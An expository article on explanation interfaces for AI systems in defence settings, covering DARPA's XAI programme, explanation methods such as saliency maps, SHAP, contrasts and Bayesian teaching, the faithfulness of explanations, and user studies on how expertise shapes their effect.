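# Explanation interfaces for AI partners in defence: matching explanations to users

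## The goal of explainable AI partners and the programme that pursued it

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows a person why the system made a recommendation or took an action. It can be an image with the influential regions marked, a paragraph of text, a few similar past cases, or a replay that the person can pause and ask questions about. Militaries are interested in these interfaces because people who work with an AI system must repeatedly decide whether to go along with it, and an answer without an explanation gives them little basis for deciding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on this problem from 2017 to 2021.

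### Two users and six questions

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind, one of them an intelligence analyst. An algorithm searches large amounts of video, images and other data and flags items for her (two trucks at a loading point, in DARPA's own illustration), and she decides which to report as evidence and which to pursue further. The flags often include false alarms. The model can also gradually stop fitting the data it receives, and she has to notice when this happens. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, she also has to spend time working out whether each item supports or contradicts the hypothesis she is already testing.

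The other is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions, or a test pilot who tries a new vehicle first. In DARPA's scenario, the vehicle explains its behaviour in an after-action review, and the operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. A record of past successes is not enough to make that decision, because field conditions often differ from the ones the designers specified, and someone may want to use the vehicle for a mission nobody planned for.

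An explanation of one decision can give the analyst all she needs to assess the disputed output in front of her, but still leave the operator unsure how to judge future missions.

David Gunning, the programme's first manager, reduced what users want to know to six questions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, paired each question with a statement that the user of an explainable system should be able to make.

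| The user's question | What the user should be able to say afterwards |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred |

The last pair does not quite match, because a user who knows why the system erred may still have no way to correct it. DARPA also promised less on correction than on its other aims. Gunning qualified that aim with "perhaps" and listed it among the measures as extra credit.

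DARPA's stated goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An end user is the person who acts on the AI's output, as opposed to its developer. She understands the AI through a mental model, her picture of how it works, which she uses to predict what it will do and where it will fail. Trust is her attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether she follows its output. An analyst may tell an interviewer that she distrusts the algorithm and still report every item it flags. If two items in ten are false alarms, she has overrelied on the system twice. Appropriate reliance would mean reporting the other eight and rejecting those two.

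An explanation is information for a user about why an AI system produced an output or took an action. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), written by members of the programme's psychology team, treated explanation as an interaction. What counts as an explanation depends on the user's knowledge and, above all, her goals, so a sentence that satisfies an engineer who asks how a system works may be useless to an operator who asks what to do if the system makes a mistake.

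### Explanation before machine learning

By 2016, researchers had been trying to make AI systems explainable for decades. The early systems reasoned with rules and symbols written by people, and they could print a trace of their inference steps. The usual example is Mycin, a medical expert system of the 1970s. Its developers found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation, so they had the program show its reasoning.

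The traces summarised a program's inner workings by listing the rules that had fired. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), judged that such a summary was not a sufficient explanation and that the systems "fell short of user needs for comprehension". The systems were also expensive to build and broke down on the complexities of the real world, so users had little use for them even though their reasoning was well documented.

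The phrase "explainable AI" had already appeared in a military setting. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a training game that the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies and Quicksilver Software made for the US Army. The player is a captain commanding a light infantry company of about 120 computer-controlled soldiers. He plans a mission, gives each platoon a task, and watches from the viewpoint of his own character on the ground.

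Suppose a trainee orders a platoon to clear a building. The AI assigns a squad to secure the perimeter and a larger unit to assault the building. It divides the assault by floor and then by room, and assigns a fire team of four to each room. A separate, faster controller makes individual soldiers take cover or return fire. Afterwards, it can be hard to see how the order led to what a given soldier did. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would conclude that their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI for their own failures.

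Their remedy was to let the captain review the mission afterwards. The captain could replay it, use a timeline to jump to events that a set of rules had marked as important, and click on any soldier to choose from a menu of questions about what that soldier's platoon was doing. Ideally, the answers would explain how the AI's knowledge and inference led from the captain's order to the behaviour on the screen.

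This was possible because the developers had written down each task with its conditions for starting, succeeding and giving up. However, the tasks departed from Army doctrine in places, partly because the experts could not agree on how to interpret it. Someone watching the soldiers would never have noticed these departures, but van Lent and colleagues expected them to matter for the explanations. *Design Recommendations to Support* describes a later system that worked with the same game. Its developers also found that they needed explicit models of behaviour to answer how and why questions, which they thought were sometimes the most useful ones.

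Systems built with machine learning no longer had those models. A neural network builds its own internal representation from data, and it contains nothing labelled "clear the floor" for an explainer to read out. DARPA illustrated the consequence with a graph of accuracy against explainability, which showed deep learning as accurate but opaque and decision trees as easier to understand but less accurate. The graph was based on widely held opinion, not measurements, but it shaped what DARPA funded. Some teams were to modify neural networks so that they learned features a person could name. Others were to start with models whose structure people could understand, such as lists of rules or diagrams of causes, and try to make them more accurate. In a third strategy, model induction, researchers leave the original model unchanged, feed it many inputs, record the outputs, and fit a simpler model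 that imitates it. The user then sees an explanation of the simpler model, and that explanation is only as good as the match between the two models.

### The programme and how its plans changed

Work began in May 2017. DARPA required each developer team to deliver an explainable model and an interface for it, and expected experts in machine learning and human-computer interaction to work together on them. Gunning had told bidders to expect eight to twelve teams, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and eleven took part. Five teams worked only on the analyst's problem, which DARPA called data analytics. Three worked only on the operator's problem, which DARPA called autonomy, and three worked on both. The eleven teams' interfaces ranged from written causal narratives to sets of well-chosen examples.

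A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, provided expertise in psychology. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself, who had worked on explanation in expert systems in the 1980s. The Naval Research Laboratory, the government's independent evaluator, drew up a framework with the psychologists' help. The developers used it as a template for their first experiments in autumn 2018.

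The framework had four conditions. One group did a task with the team's system and saw no explanations. A second saw an explanation for every recommendation or action, and a third saw only partial explanations, so that researchers could find out which features mattered. A fourth used a standard, unexplainable system. Teams needed to compare the groups that saw explanations with both the first and fourth groups. Users of an explainable system may outperform users of the standard one because the underlying model is better. Only the comparison with the first group, the prediction-only condition, isolates the effect of the explanations, because those users see answers from the same model.

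DARPA's Matt Turek reported in 2021 that the programme's teams had run studies with about 12,700 people. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Turek, divides them into 10,800 who took part unsupervised, as people do on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 whom a researcher guided through the experiment. Because 85 per cent of the participants were unsupervised, the studies provide a lot of evidence about people in general but less about analysts and drone operators.

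DARPA originally wanted results it could compare directly. In its call for proposals, it said it hoped to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". Teams would choose their own test problems for the first 18 months, and the evaluator would set common ones for the remaining 30. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a programme update (Gunning, 2017), still included this plan, but by 2019 it had been dropped. Gunning and Aha described a second phase in which the developers and the evaluator chose the problems together, and the schedule now listed "government evaluations" instead of "comparative evaluations". The change let each team work on a problem that suited its method. It also means that the 11 interfaces can't be ranked by how well they explained, because they explained different things to people doing different tasks.

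The psychology team's assignment also shrank. DARPA had asked for a computational model of explanation, which was to be software that predicted how effective a given explanation would be. Its predictions were to be tested each year against the developers' results. A working version would have let designers try out an interface before testing it with users. The 2017 schedule still included the software, but the 2019 schedule replaced "computational" with "theoretical" and listed the deliverable as a "final model of explanation". The papers Clancey lists from his own part in the work are mostly literature reviews, principles of explanation and recommendations about measurement. These are useful, but developers still have to test their explanations with users.

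The programme also did not produce a technique that works for everyone. In his 2021 summary, Turek distinguished between developers, who use explanations to refine a system, end users, who need help with a decision, and regulators, who want to know whether the system's pattern of decisions is defensible. He reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Turek gave no effect sizes, so these findings are best read as the managers' judgement of a very mixed set of studies.

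### From explanation to performance

The psychology team's most lasting contribution to the programme was a diagram of what should happen when a user receives an explanation along with an AI's recommendation. If the explanation is good and the user finds it satisfying, it improves her mental model of the AI. The better mental model lets her perform her task better, and her initial trust or mistrust gives way to trust and reliance that fit the system's real strengths. Hoffman and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis and attached a separate measurement to each stage so that researchers could see where the sequence failed.

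| Stage | What researchers measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Goodness | Researchers who did not build the system judge its explanations against a checklist, for clarity and precision among other things |
| User's reaction | Satisfaction | Users rate the explanations after working with the system |
| Mental model | Understanding | Users predict what the system will do in new situations |
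| Task | Performance | Researchers score how well users do the work that the system supports |
| Trust and reliance | Appropriateness | Researchers check whether users know when to follow the system and when not to |

The psychologists built the goodness and satisfaction instruments from the same literature, but different people make the two judgments at different times. An outside expert judges goodness and can do so before any user has seen the explanation. Users judge satisfaction after seeing it, and they may find that an explanation the expert rated clear and precise leaves out what they needed. Hoffman and colleagues defined satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, so users can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system.

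The satisfaction questionnaire shows that measurement was still at an early stage. Its items cover whether the explanation is detailed enough, serves the user's goals and lets the user judge when to trust the system. The team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, most of them computer scientists or other researchers, which items belonged. Average agreement was 0.60 among the computer scientists and 0.43 among those who called themselves researchers, against a recommended minimum of 0.50, which the team accepted as reasonably high. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how a cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. This difference was large but, with so few raters, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

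The bad explanations had little substance, included irrelevant details and were partly false, so the questionnaire can probably distinguish a careful explanation from a botched one. The test did not include a fluent, detailed explanation that was wrong, which is the kind most likely to mislead an analyst.

A better mental model of an algorithm does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Turek described a study in which radiologists saw an algorithm's assessment of whether a patient had a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, along with examples chosen to teach them why it had reached that result. They became better at predicting the algorithm's output than at predicting the condition. That is a success for someone who has to test the algorithm, but it helps the patient only if radiologists use their understanding to overrule the algorithm when it is wrong, and a test of understanding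 cannot show whether they do.

The final row of the table is also problematic because DARPA's category "appropriate trust and reliance" combines trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour. A team could therefore report a rise in questionnaire scores under that heading without observing whether anyone overruled a wrong recommendation.

Researchers have still not settled these problems. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review, called for validated questionnaires and some integration of the competing evaluation frameworks. The same year, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow returned to the 2016 vision in a seminar talk titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", which *Explainability in Focus* records. In her restatement, an explanation should give the reasoning behind a decision, increase the user's understanding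 of the AI, and be useful enough to someone without AI knowledge to produce appropriate trust.

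## How an explanation interface selects and presents an explanation

An explanation interface takes information from the model, selects part of it, puts that part into a form such as a picture or a sentence, and shows it to the user at a particular moment. In some designs, the user can then ask for more. A mistake at any step can spoil the explanation, and early mistakes tend to be hard to notice because the user sees only the finished display.

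Suppose a detector marks a long vehicle at the edge of a wood in an aerial photograph. It labels the vehicle a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.82. "Fuel tanker" scores 0.13, and all other labels total 0.05. The analyst has to decide whether to report a launcher, and an interface could explain this output to her in several ways.

### Raw material from the model

Many interfaces start with a saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) makes such maps without access to the model's inner workings. It covers random parts of the photograph, runs the detector on each partly covered copy, and records the launcher score. Pixels that were usually visible when the score was high come out bright. Grad-CAM, another common method, does use the network's inner workings. It calculates how strongly the neurons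 in a late layer affect the score and projects the result back onto the image. Either map might show a bright patch over the long tube on the vehicle's back, but the analyst can't tell from it whether the network registered a launch tube there or only a dark stripe.

Feature contributions are numbers assigned to parts of the input. A method called SHAP takes the difference between the model's average output and its output for this image, and divides it among the features. If the average launcher score is 0.10, the tube might add 0.50, the vehicle's length 0.20 and the nearby trees 0.17, while the rounded end of the body subtracts 0.15, for a total of 0.82. The analyst can see that the model counts the trees as evidence for a launcher, perhaps because many launchers in the training photographs stood among trees.

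A list of contributions does not show how the features work together. For example, the tube might count only if the vehicle is also long. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020), which describes visual and written explanations for a network that steers a drone, acknowledges this limit. The paper also reports that some of the explanations made no sense, and attributes this to the network's imperfect training. A user who saw one would not know whether the network or the explanation method was at fault.

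Users don't need to know about neural networks to understand an explanation that shows similar training cases. Raytheon BBN's Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS), which answers questions about images, retrieves cases from its training data that support its answer. For the vehicle by the wood, it might show four earlier photographs of launchers, which the analyst can compare with the new one. But if the system retrieves only supporting cases, she won't see the photographs of tankers that look just as similar to the new one.

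A contrast explains why the detector chose "launcher" over "tanker". The EQUAS team's method takes the original photograph and a second one that the model assigned to the rejected class. It looks for a small region in each, such that pasting the second region over the first shifts the model's output towards the rejected class. Here the two regions might be the launcher's tube and the smooth curve of a tanker's tank.

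*Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this method in which laypeople learned to distinguish similar bird species and then classified new pictures from memory. Those who saw contrasts after their mistakes averaged 78.77 per cent correct, compared with 74.29 per cent for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.09 per cent for those who saw no explanation. The test measured what people had learned about birds, so it doesn't show whether contrasts help anyone judge a classifier.

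Contrasts can also give people false beliefs about causes. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* describes two experiments in which an AI predicted salaries. Participants who saw a contrast gave higher estimates of how strongly the factors caused salary than participants who saw only the prediction, although the AI had learned only associations. Similarly, if the interface told an analyst that the detector would have answered "tanker" without the trees, she might take this as a fact about where the enemy parks launchers, when it only describes the detector.

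An interface can use another kind of information to explain systems that act. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected reward, which is the total of points for good results and penalties for bad ones. If the programmers keep the types of reward separate, an interface can show the parts of that total. A team at Oregon State University let programmers label the types of reward for this sort of purpose. Suppose the drone that took the photograph can make a low or a high pass for a second look.

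| Action | Picture quality | Battery use | Collision risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pass | 60 | −15 | −20 | 25 |
| High pass | 35 | −10 | −5 | 20 |

The drone chooses the low pass because the better picture outweighs the extra risk. The breakdown shows this trade-off to the operator, who may disagree with it. But the numbers are only predictions. If the agent underestimates the danger from power lines, the breakdown will repeat the error. It will also omit anything the programmers forgot to reward.

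### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Users can easily judge whether an explanation is clear, but usually not whether it is faithful. If the detector had relied mainly on the trees, a sentence that gave the tube as the reason would still be clear, and the analyst would probably believe it because she would have looked at the tube herself.

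This is a particular risk when a separate system writes the explanation. In one approach that Gunning and Aha describe, a second network learns to generate explanations without identifying the features that the first one used. It could learn from human descriptions that launchers have tubes, and then mention a tube whenever the label is "launcher", whether or not the first network used that feature.

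User ratings can't establish whether an explanation reflects a network's computation, because judges who can't see that computation can only assess whether a reason is sensible. Human judges rated the EQUAS team's written explanations as good as or better than human ones 55.6 per cent of the time, up from 49.5 per cent for an earlier system. The team's explanations do have some connection to the output, because the system chooses among competing answers by comparing the explanations for them. This raised the accuracy of two models by 4.5 and 1.2 percentage points.

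A saliency map comes from the model itself, but it also depends on choices the method's designers made. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that RISE averages over many masks. A method that looked for the single best mask would probably highlight one region and omit others that also mattered. For the same detector output, an analyst could therefore see only the tube highlighted on one map, and both the tube and the trees on another. RISE also measures the detector's response to partly covered photographs, which may be unlike anything in the detector's training data.

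The display can leave out information that the explanation method got right. LIME, an early and influential method, fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input. According to Yang and colleagues, its developers showed users only the features with positive weights. In the launcher example, this would hide the rounded end of the body, the best evidence that the vehicle is a tanker.

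Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input. If the map highlights the tube, they can paint over the tube and run the detector again. If the map is faithful, the launcher score should fall more than it does when they paint over an unmarked area of the same size. They can also replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

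A different test compares an explanation with human opinion. SHAP's developers asked people to assign weights to features and compared their answers with SHAP's. Agreement is reassuring if the people understand the model, but the analyst's agreement may only mean that the explanation matches her expectations.

The EQUAS team used human opinion to change the model instead. Networks that answer questions about images often rely on superficial patterns, such as which answer usually goes with a certain wording. The team collected maps of the regions people considered important for 6 per cent of the training images, and trained a network to rely on the same regions. On a test designed to defeat the superficial patterns, the network scored 46.73 per cent, compared with 41.17 per cent for earlier approaches built on the same base network. The improvement suggests that the earlier networks had relied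 on superficial patterns. Training a network this way also makes saliency maps harder to use as a check, because it will tend to produce maps that look right to people.

### Selecting what to show

Even a faithful method produces more material than an analyst can read, so the interface has to leave most of it out. The team at the University of California, Berkeley distinguished two ways of choosing what to show. A reflexive explanation comes directly from the model, without any representation of the user. For a rational explanation, the system uses a model of the user's beliefs to decide what to show her.

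A reflexive interface would highlight the tube on every launcher, because the tube always contributes most to the score. A rational interface could take into account that the analyst already expects the tube to matter, and show her the contribution from the trees, which she doesn't expect. This is more useful if the system is right about her beliefs. If it is wrong, it will leave out what she needed, and she may not realise anything is missing.

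Rutgers University's team turned this kind of selection into a formula. Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, proposed explaining a model by showing people a small subset of data. In Bayesian teaching, a program acts as a teacher. It looks for examples that would lead a learner to a target conclusion, and the target is whatever the AI concluded. If D is a set of examples and Θ is the target, the probability of choosing D is:

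P(choose D, given Θ) = [P(learner infers Θ, given D) × P(D)] ÷ [the sum of the same product over all candidate sets]

P(D) is the designer's preference for a set before considering its effect on the learner. It can, for instance, favour small sets, which take less time to study. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the launcher example, Θ is the detector's label for the vehicle, and the program might have three sets of training photographs to choose from.

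| Candidate set | Probability that the learner infers "launcher" | Chance of selection with equal preferences | Preference for small sets | Chance of selection with that preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clear photographs | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Four clear photographs | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Four confusing photographs | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

With equal preferences, the first set's chance is 0.90 divided by 1.80, or 0.50. The preference for small sets changes the three products to 0.18, 0.24 and 0.12, which total 0.54. The four clear photographs then become the most likely choice. In practice, a designer can take the set with the highest probability.

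The learner's probabilities come from a program that stands in for the user. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied the method to an AI that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Their stand-in had the same structure as the AI but learned from only four X-rays at a time. The researchers sampled 10,000 sets of four, each with one correct positive, one correct negative, one false alarm and one miss. They kept sets that led the stand-in to give the AI's answer with near certainty. They had to replace the AI's final decision rule with one that the formula could handle, so the examples explain the modified AI. The modified AI was slightly more accurate than the original.

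The stand-in is a weak point because a radiologist doesn't learn the way a neural network does. Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the learner produces unreliable and confusing explanations. The formula also has no term for the correct answer. If the vehicle by the wood is really a tanker, the program will still search for the photographs that best lead the analyst to "launcher". Those photographs might help her see how the detector went wrong, or make its mistake look reasonable.

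### Tests of Bayesian teaching with users

The largest test used a network that classifies everyday photographs. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, showed people a picture and two labels, and asked which label the network had chosen. One picture showed a barn that the network had classified as a flagpole. People without explanations tended to predict that the network would agree with them, which the researchers called belief projection. The table compares 76 of these people with 66 who saw selected examples and saliency maps.

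| Correct predictions of the network's label | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.83% | 55.04% |
| Pictures the network got right | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Pictures the network got wrong | 32.54% | 43.98% |

The explanations made people more likely to predict a mistake, whether or not the network had made one. This raised their overall accuracy because the experiment contained twice as many of the network's errors as its correct answers. Few militaries would field a classifier with that error rate. If the rates in the table held for a network that was right nine times out of ten, people would correctly predict its label about 80 per cent of the time without explanations and about 75 per cent with them. The explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the network was wrong on more than about 36 per cent of pictures. An analyst might still want them if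 missing an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

The experiment had 15 conditions and 631 participants, which let the researchers separate the effects of the maps and the examples. The maps accounted for the increased suspicion. Examples made no significant difference overall, but when the network was right, those that the Bayesian teaching program rated as helpful worked better than random ones. When the network was wrong, which is when an analyst most needs a warning, the program's ratings did not predict which examples would help.

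In the much smaller X-ray study, seven radiology residents and a medical student correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis on six of eight X-rays on average, although the AI was wrong on half of them. They were also more likely to certify the AI for cases it got right. However, the study had no comparison group that made predictions without an explanation. Along with the examples, participants saw a map of the AI's estimated probability of a collapsed lung at each point on the X-ray, and the AI based its diagnosis on these probabilities. Participants could therefore have done well by answering "collapsed lung" whenever the map was bright, without learning anything from the examples.

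### Choosing a form

The selected material still needs a form, and different forms answer different questions from DARPA's list of six. The analyst could see the detector's output in any of these ways:

| Display | What she sees | Question it answers | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A bright patch over the tube and a fainter one over the trees | Why did you do that? | What the detector registered in those places |
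| Contrast | The tube beside a tanker's curved tank, with a note that swapping them changes the label | Why not something else? | Why it rejected labels other than "tanker" |
| Similar cases | Four training photographs with the detector's labels and the correct ones | Why did you do that? When do you fail, if the cases include errors | Whether the four cases are typical |
| Confidence figure | 82 per cent | When can I trust you? | What the figure rests on |

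Users can rely on the confidence figure only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 82 of every 100 vehicles with this score are launchers. A detector can be well calibrated on its training data but overconfident in a new region. None of the four displays shows how to correct an error.

EQUAS presented four modes of explanation together: statements, visualisations, cases and rejections of alternative answers. Its designers based this combination on how people construct arguments and teach. For the statements, the team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons were active, the system could write that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Oregon State's system similarly extracted a few features from each decision network and let experts describe them. Both designs depend on how well human words fit what the network has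 learned. A neuron matched to wheels, for example, may also respond to other round things.

Users who ask "When do you succeed?" or "When do you fail?" need an explanation of the whole system. The EQUAS team wrote a four-rule explanation by hand after exploring its question-answering model's record. For example, the model was almost always right about sports and animals and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. The team then asked online participants, about 200 in each group, to predict whether the model would answer various questions correctly. The rules were accurate and always on the screen, but they helped only slightly. Participants who saw them were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for those who didn't.

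*Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* describes a way to generate such summaries for a detector that searches simulated drone images, with different sentences for different users. One user reads that the detector produced many low-confidence detections at close range, while another reads that it is highly confident at long range. Someone who read only one summary would know only half of how the detector's confidence varies with range, so tailoring an explanation can also leave out too much.

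Users of autonomous vehicles need explanations of plans as well as of labels. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) for simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. The user has to decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better for a mission. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) divides the explanation into three parts. A written "What" explanation compares what each drone does, and a "Why" explanation attributes the difference to the drones' competencies, which the developers identified through experiments with counterfactuals. "Where" explanations highlight risks on a map, because terrain such as a ridge is hard to describe in a sentence. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) adds that COGLE's vocabulary combined terms people understand with terms the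 machine could process.

Other drone interfaces fill in templates. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes one that receives a message whenever a drone makes a major change to its behaviour, for example because of the weather. The interface selects the matching template and fills in the blanks with data from the drone. This keeps the wording consistent, but the designers must anticipate every kind of reason for a change.

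In a study by Chiyah Garcia (2018), operators did best with explanations that gave several possible reasons in few words. The reasons came from a model of the vehicle's behaviour, which the researchers built by having an expert explain it aloud. Offering several reasons makes sense with this method, because the expert may not know which reason actually applied.

### Choosing the moment

An explanation can reach the user before she decides, while the system is acting, or after the event. In COGLE's user study, users saw the explanation after choosing a drone. This was meant to teach them to choose better on later missions, much as the captain in Full Spectrum Command learned by questioning his soldiers after a battle. The explanations had only a small effect. COGLE's developers, Stefik and colleagues, concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, when users could apply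 them to the current mission, but the study did not compare the two timings.

An experiment by the EQUAS team gives some support to explaining first. A navigation agent received written directions through a photorealistic building. The researchers displayed its five highest-ranked routes and asked a person to choose one. On a measure of how closely the route followed the directions, the agent scored 60.2 per cent alone and 69.0 per cent with a person choosing. Always choosing the best of the five routes would have averaged 84.6 per cent, so people achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. Part of the gain may have come from adding human judgement, because the experiment did not test people choosing without seeing the routes.

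Explanations that arrive during a mission compete for the operator's attention with everything else on the screen. To avoid overloading the operator, the developers of the template system also built a model that ranks alerts. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes using a language model to adjust explanations to the urgency of the situation and the user's expertise. Postponing explanations during an emergency lets the operator concentrate, but that is also when she most needs to know why a vehicle has changed course.

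### Letting the user ask for more

Designers can avoid some of these guesses by letting users look for what they want. Oregon State's interface gave test pilots access to thousands of decisions by an agent playing a strategy game. Nobody could read an explanation of each one, so the team based its design on information foraging theory, which compares a person searching for information with an animal searching for food. The person follows cues about where useful information might be and weighs its likely value against the effort of reaching it.

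Links and labels must therefore give users a good idea of what lies behind them. A reviewer of the drone's flight could start with a timeline, notice a point where the expected reward dropped sharply, open that decision, and then look at the reward breakdown or a saliency map. The design fails if the cues don't lead the reviewer to the decisions that need checking. If the agent was confident but wrong, for example, the timeline might show no drop, and the reviewer would pass over the decision. Researchers at Oregon State later studied how different users coped with such displays.

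EQUAS also lets users explore the evidence in each of its four modes, and its team came to value this interaction more than the explanations. Ferguson and colleagues reported that static explanations had limited, though mostly positive, effects. They described a progression from explanations that show how a model works, to explanations adapted to the user's needs, and then to a shared context that the user and the system both maintain. In that shared context, users can change the system by changing the explanation.

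The team tried this with a detector that had to recognise a new type of aircraft from a single photograph. In one version, the system offered five features and the user picked one to count against a match. Online participants picked a feature that improved the detector 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. But their bad choices did so much harm that the average improvement was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another version, users painted distinguishing parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip, and the system returned the images it ranked most similar. Users could then mark regions in those images as right or wrong. People who knew something about the underlying system appeared to do better than the online participants. Some users discovered that they could improve the detector just by marking wrong matches, which the designers had not expected.

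## How the user's expertise and role change what an explanation does

The same explanation can help one user, make no difference to a second and mislead a third. Suppose the launcher detector shows three people that the trees contributed 0.17 to its score. A developer recognises a fault in the training photographs and collects better ones. An experienced analyst has already identified the vehicle by its tube, so the number doesn't affect her judgement. A new analyst takes the number to mean that launchers usually park near woods, and starts reporting tankers parked there as launchers.

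To test whether expertise changes the effect of an explanation, researchers have to observe both experts and novices with and without it. If both groups see the explanation throughout a task, and experts finish in 20 minutes and novices in 30, this shows only that experts are faster. Even if the explanation saves experts one minute and novices five, designers can show it to everyone. They need to match explanations to users only if an explanation helps one group and hurts the other, or if the two groups do best with different explanations.

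### Four ways in which users differ

A user's role is what she has to do with the AI's output. A developer can change the model, a tester has to find the conditions in which it fails, a commander decides whether to use it on a mission, and an operator has to accept or reject one output, sometimes within seconds. If an explanation shows that a vehicle detector counts trees as evidence of a vehicle, the developer can act on this by changing the model, but the operator can only look at the vehicle again.

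Domain expertise is knowledge of the work itself, such as flying or reading aerial photographs. Familiarity with AI is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. Both are often called "expertise", but a pilot with 3,000 flying hours may never have seen a saliency map, and the engineer who programmed the map may be unable to tell a launcher from a tanker.

Users also differ in how much attention they can spare, which, unlike their expertise or role, can change from one minute to the next. A pilot has almost no spare attention while landing in a crosswind but plenty in the debriefing an hour later.

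### Novices and experts in a building task

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) compared people of different skill working with the same AI teammate in the video game Minecraft. The researchers came from the Georgia Institute of Technology and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military. Each participant and a software-controlled "cobot" (collaborative robot) had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The cobot could gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the human could build. They shared materials through a chest and could not talk to each other, although the human could always see the cobot's view of the game.

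The cobot chose its actions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ended in an action such as chopping birch wood. It used a second tree to infer whether the human was building, chopping or crafting. One version of the display gave no explanation, another showed a short status phrase with the cobot's current action, and a third showed the whole tree with the active branches highlighted.

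In the first of two studies, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers stopped them to ask what was happening, how the cobot was making decisions and what it would do next. In the second study, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house themselves, first alone and then once with each display. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

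| Task | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Watching: understand the cobot's decisions | Better than no explanation | Better than no explanation and better than the phrase |
| Watching: predict the cobot's behaviour | No clear gain | Better than no explanation |
| Building: novices | Faster than with no explanation | No gain, and slower than with the phrase |
| Building: experts | Slower than with no explanation (both displays taken together) | Slower than with no explanation (both displays taken together) |

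The tree gave spectators the best understanding of the cobot, but it didn't help anyone build faster. Participants had to answer questions about how to read a tree before they used one, so trouble reading it probably wasn't the reason. Novices, who were busy building a house, did better with a phrase they could read at a glance.

The experts' result meets the strict version of the matching claim, because explanations slowed them down while the phrase sped novices up. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a teammate designed to be helpful, so the display took up their attention and they learned little from it. In another comparison that supports this, half the participants saw only how the cobot chose its actions, and the other half also saw its guesses about what they were doing. Experts were slower with the fuller display, while novices showed no significant difference.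 But the researchers did not record where people looked, and they do not report a significant difference on their workload questionnaire.

The researchers also divided participants into experts and novices after collecting the data. They used solo times, so responses to the explanations could not affect the grouping, but with 13 novices and 17 experts the result needs repeating. The novices were slower players who already knew the game, and a new drone operator might find even the status phrase distracting. The cobot also behaved sensibly throughout. The experts might have welcomed an explanation if it had started stockpiling the wrong stone.

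Experts and novices gave similar ratings afterwards. Both groups judged the cobot more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its tree, even though it ran the same program each time and the display had slowed the experts down.

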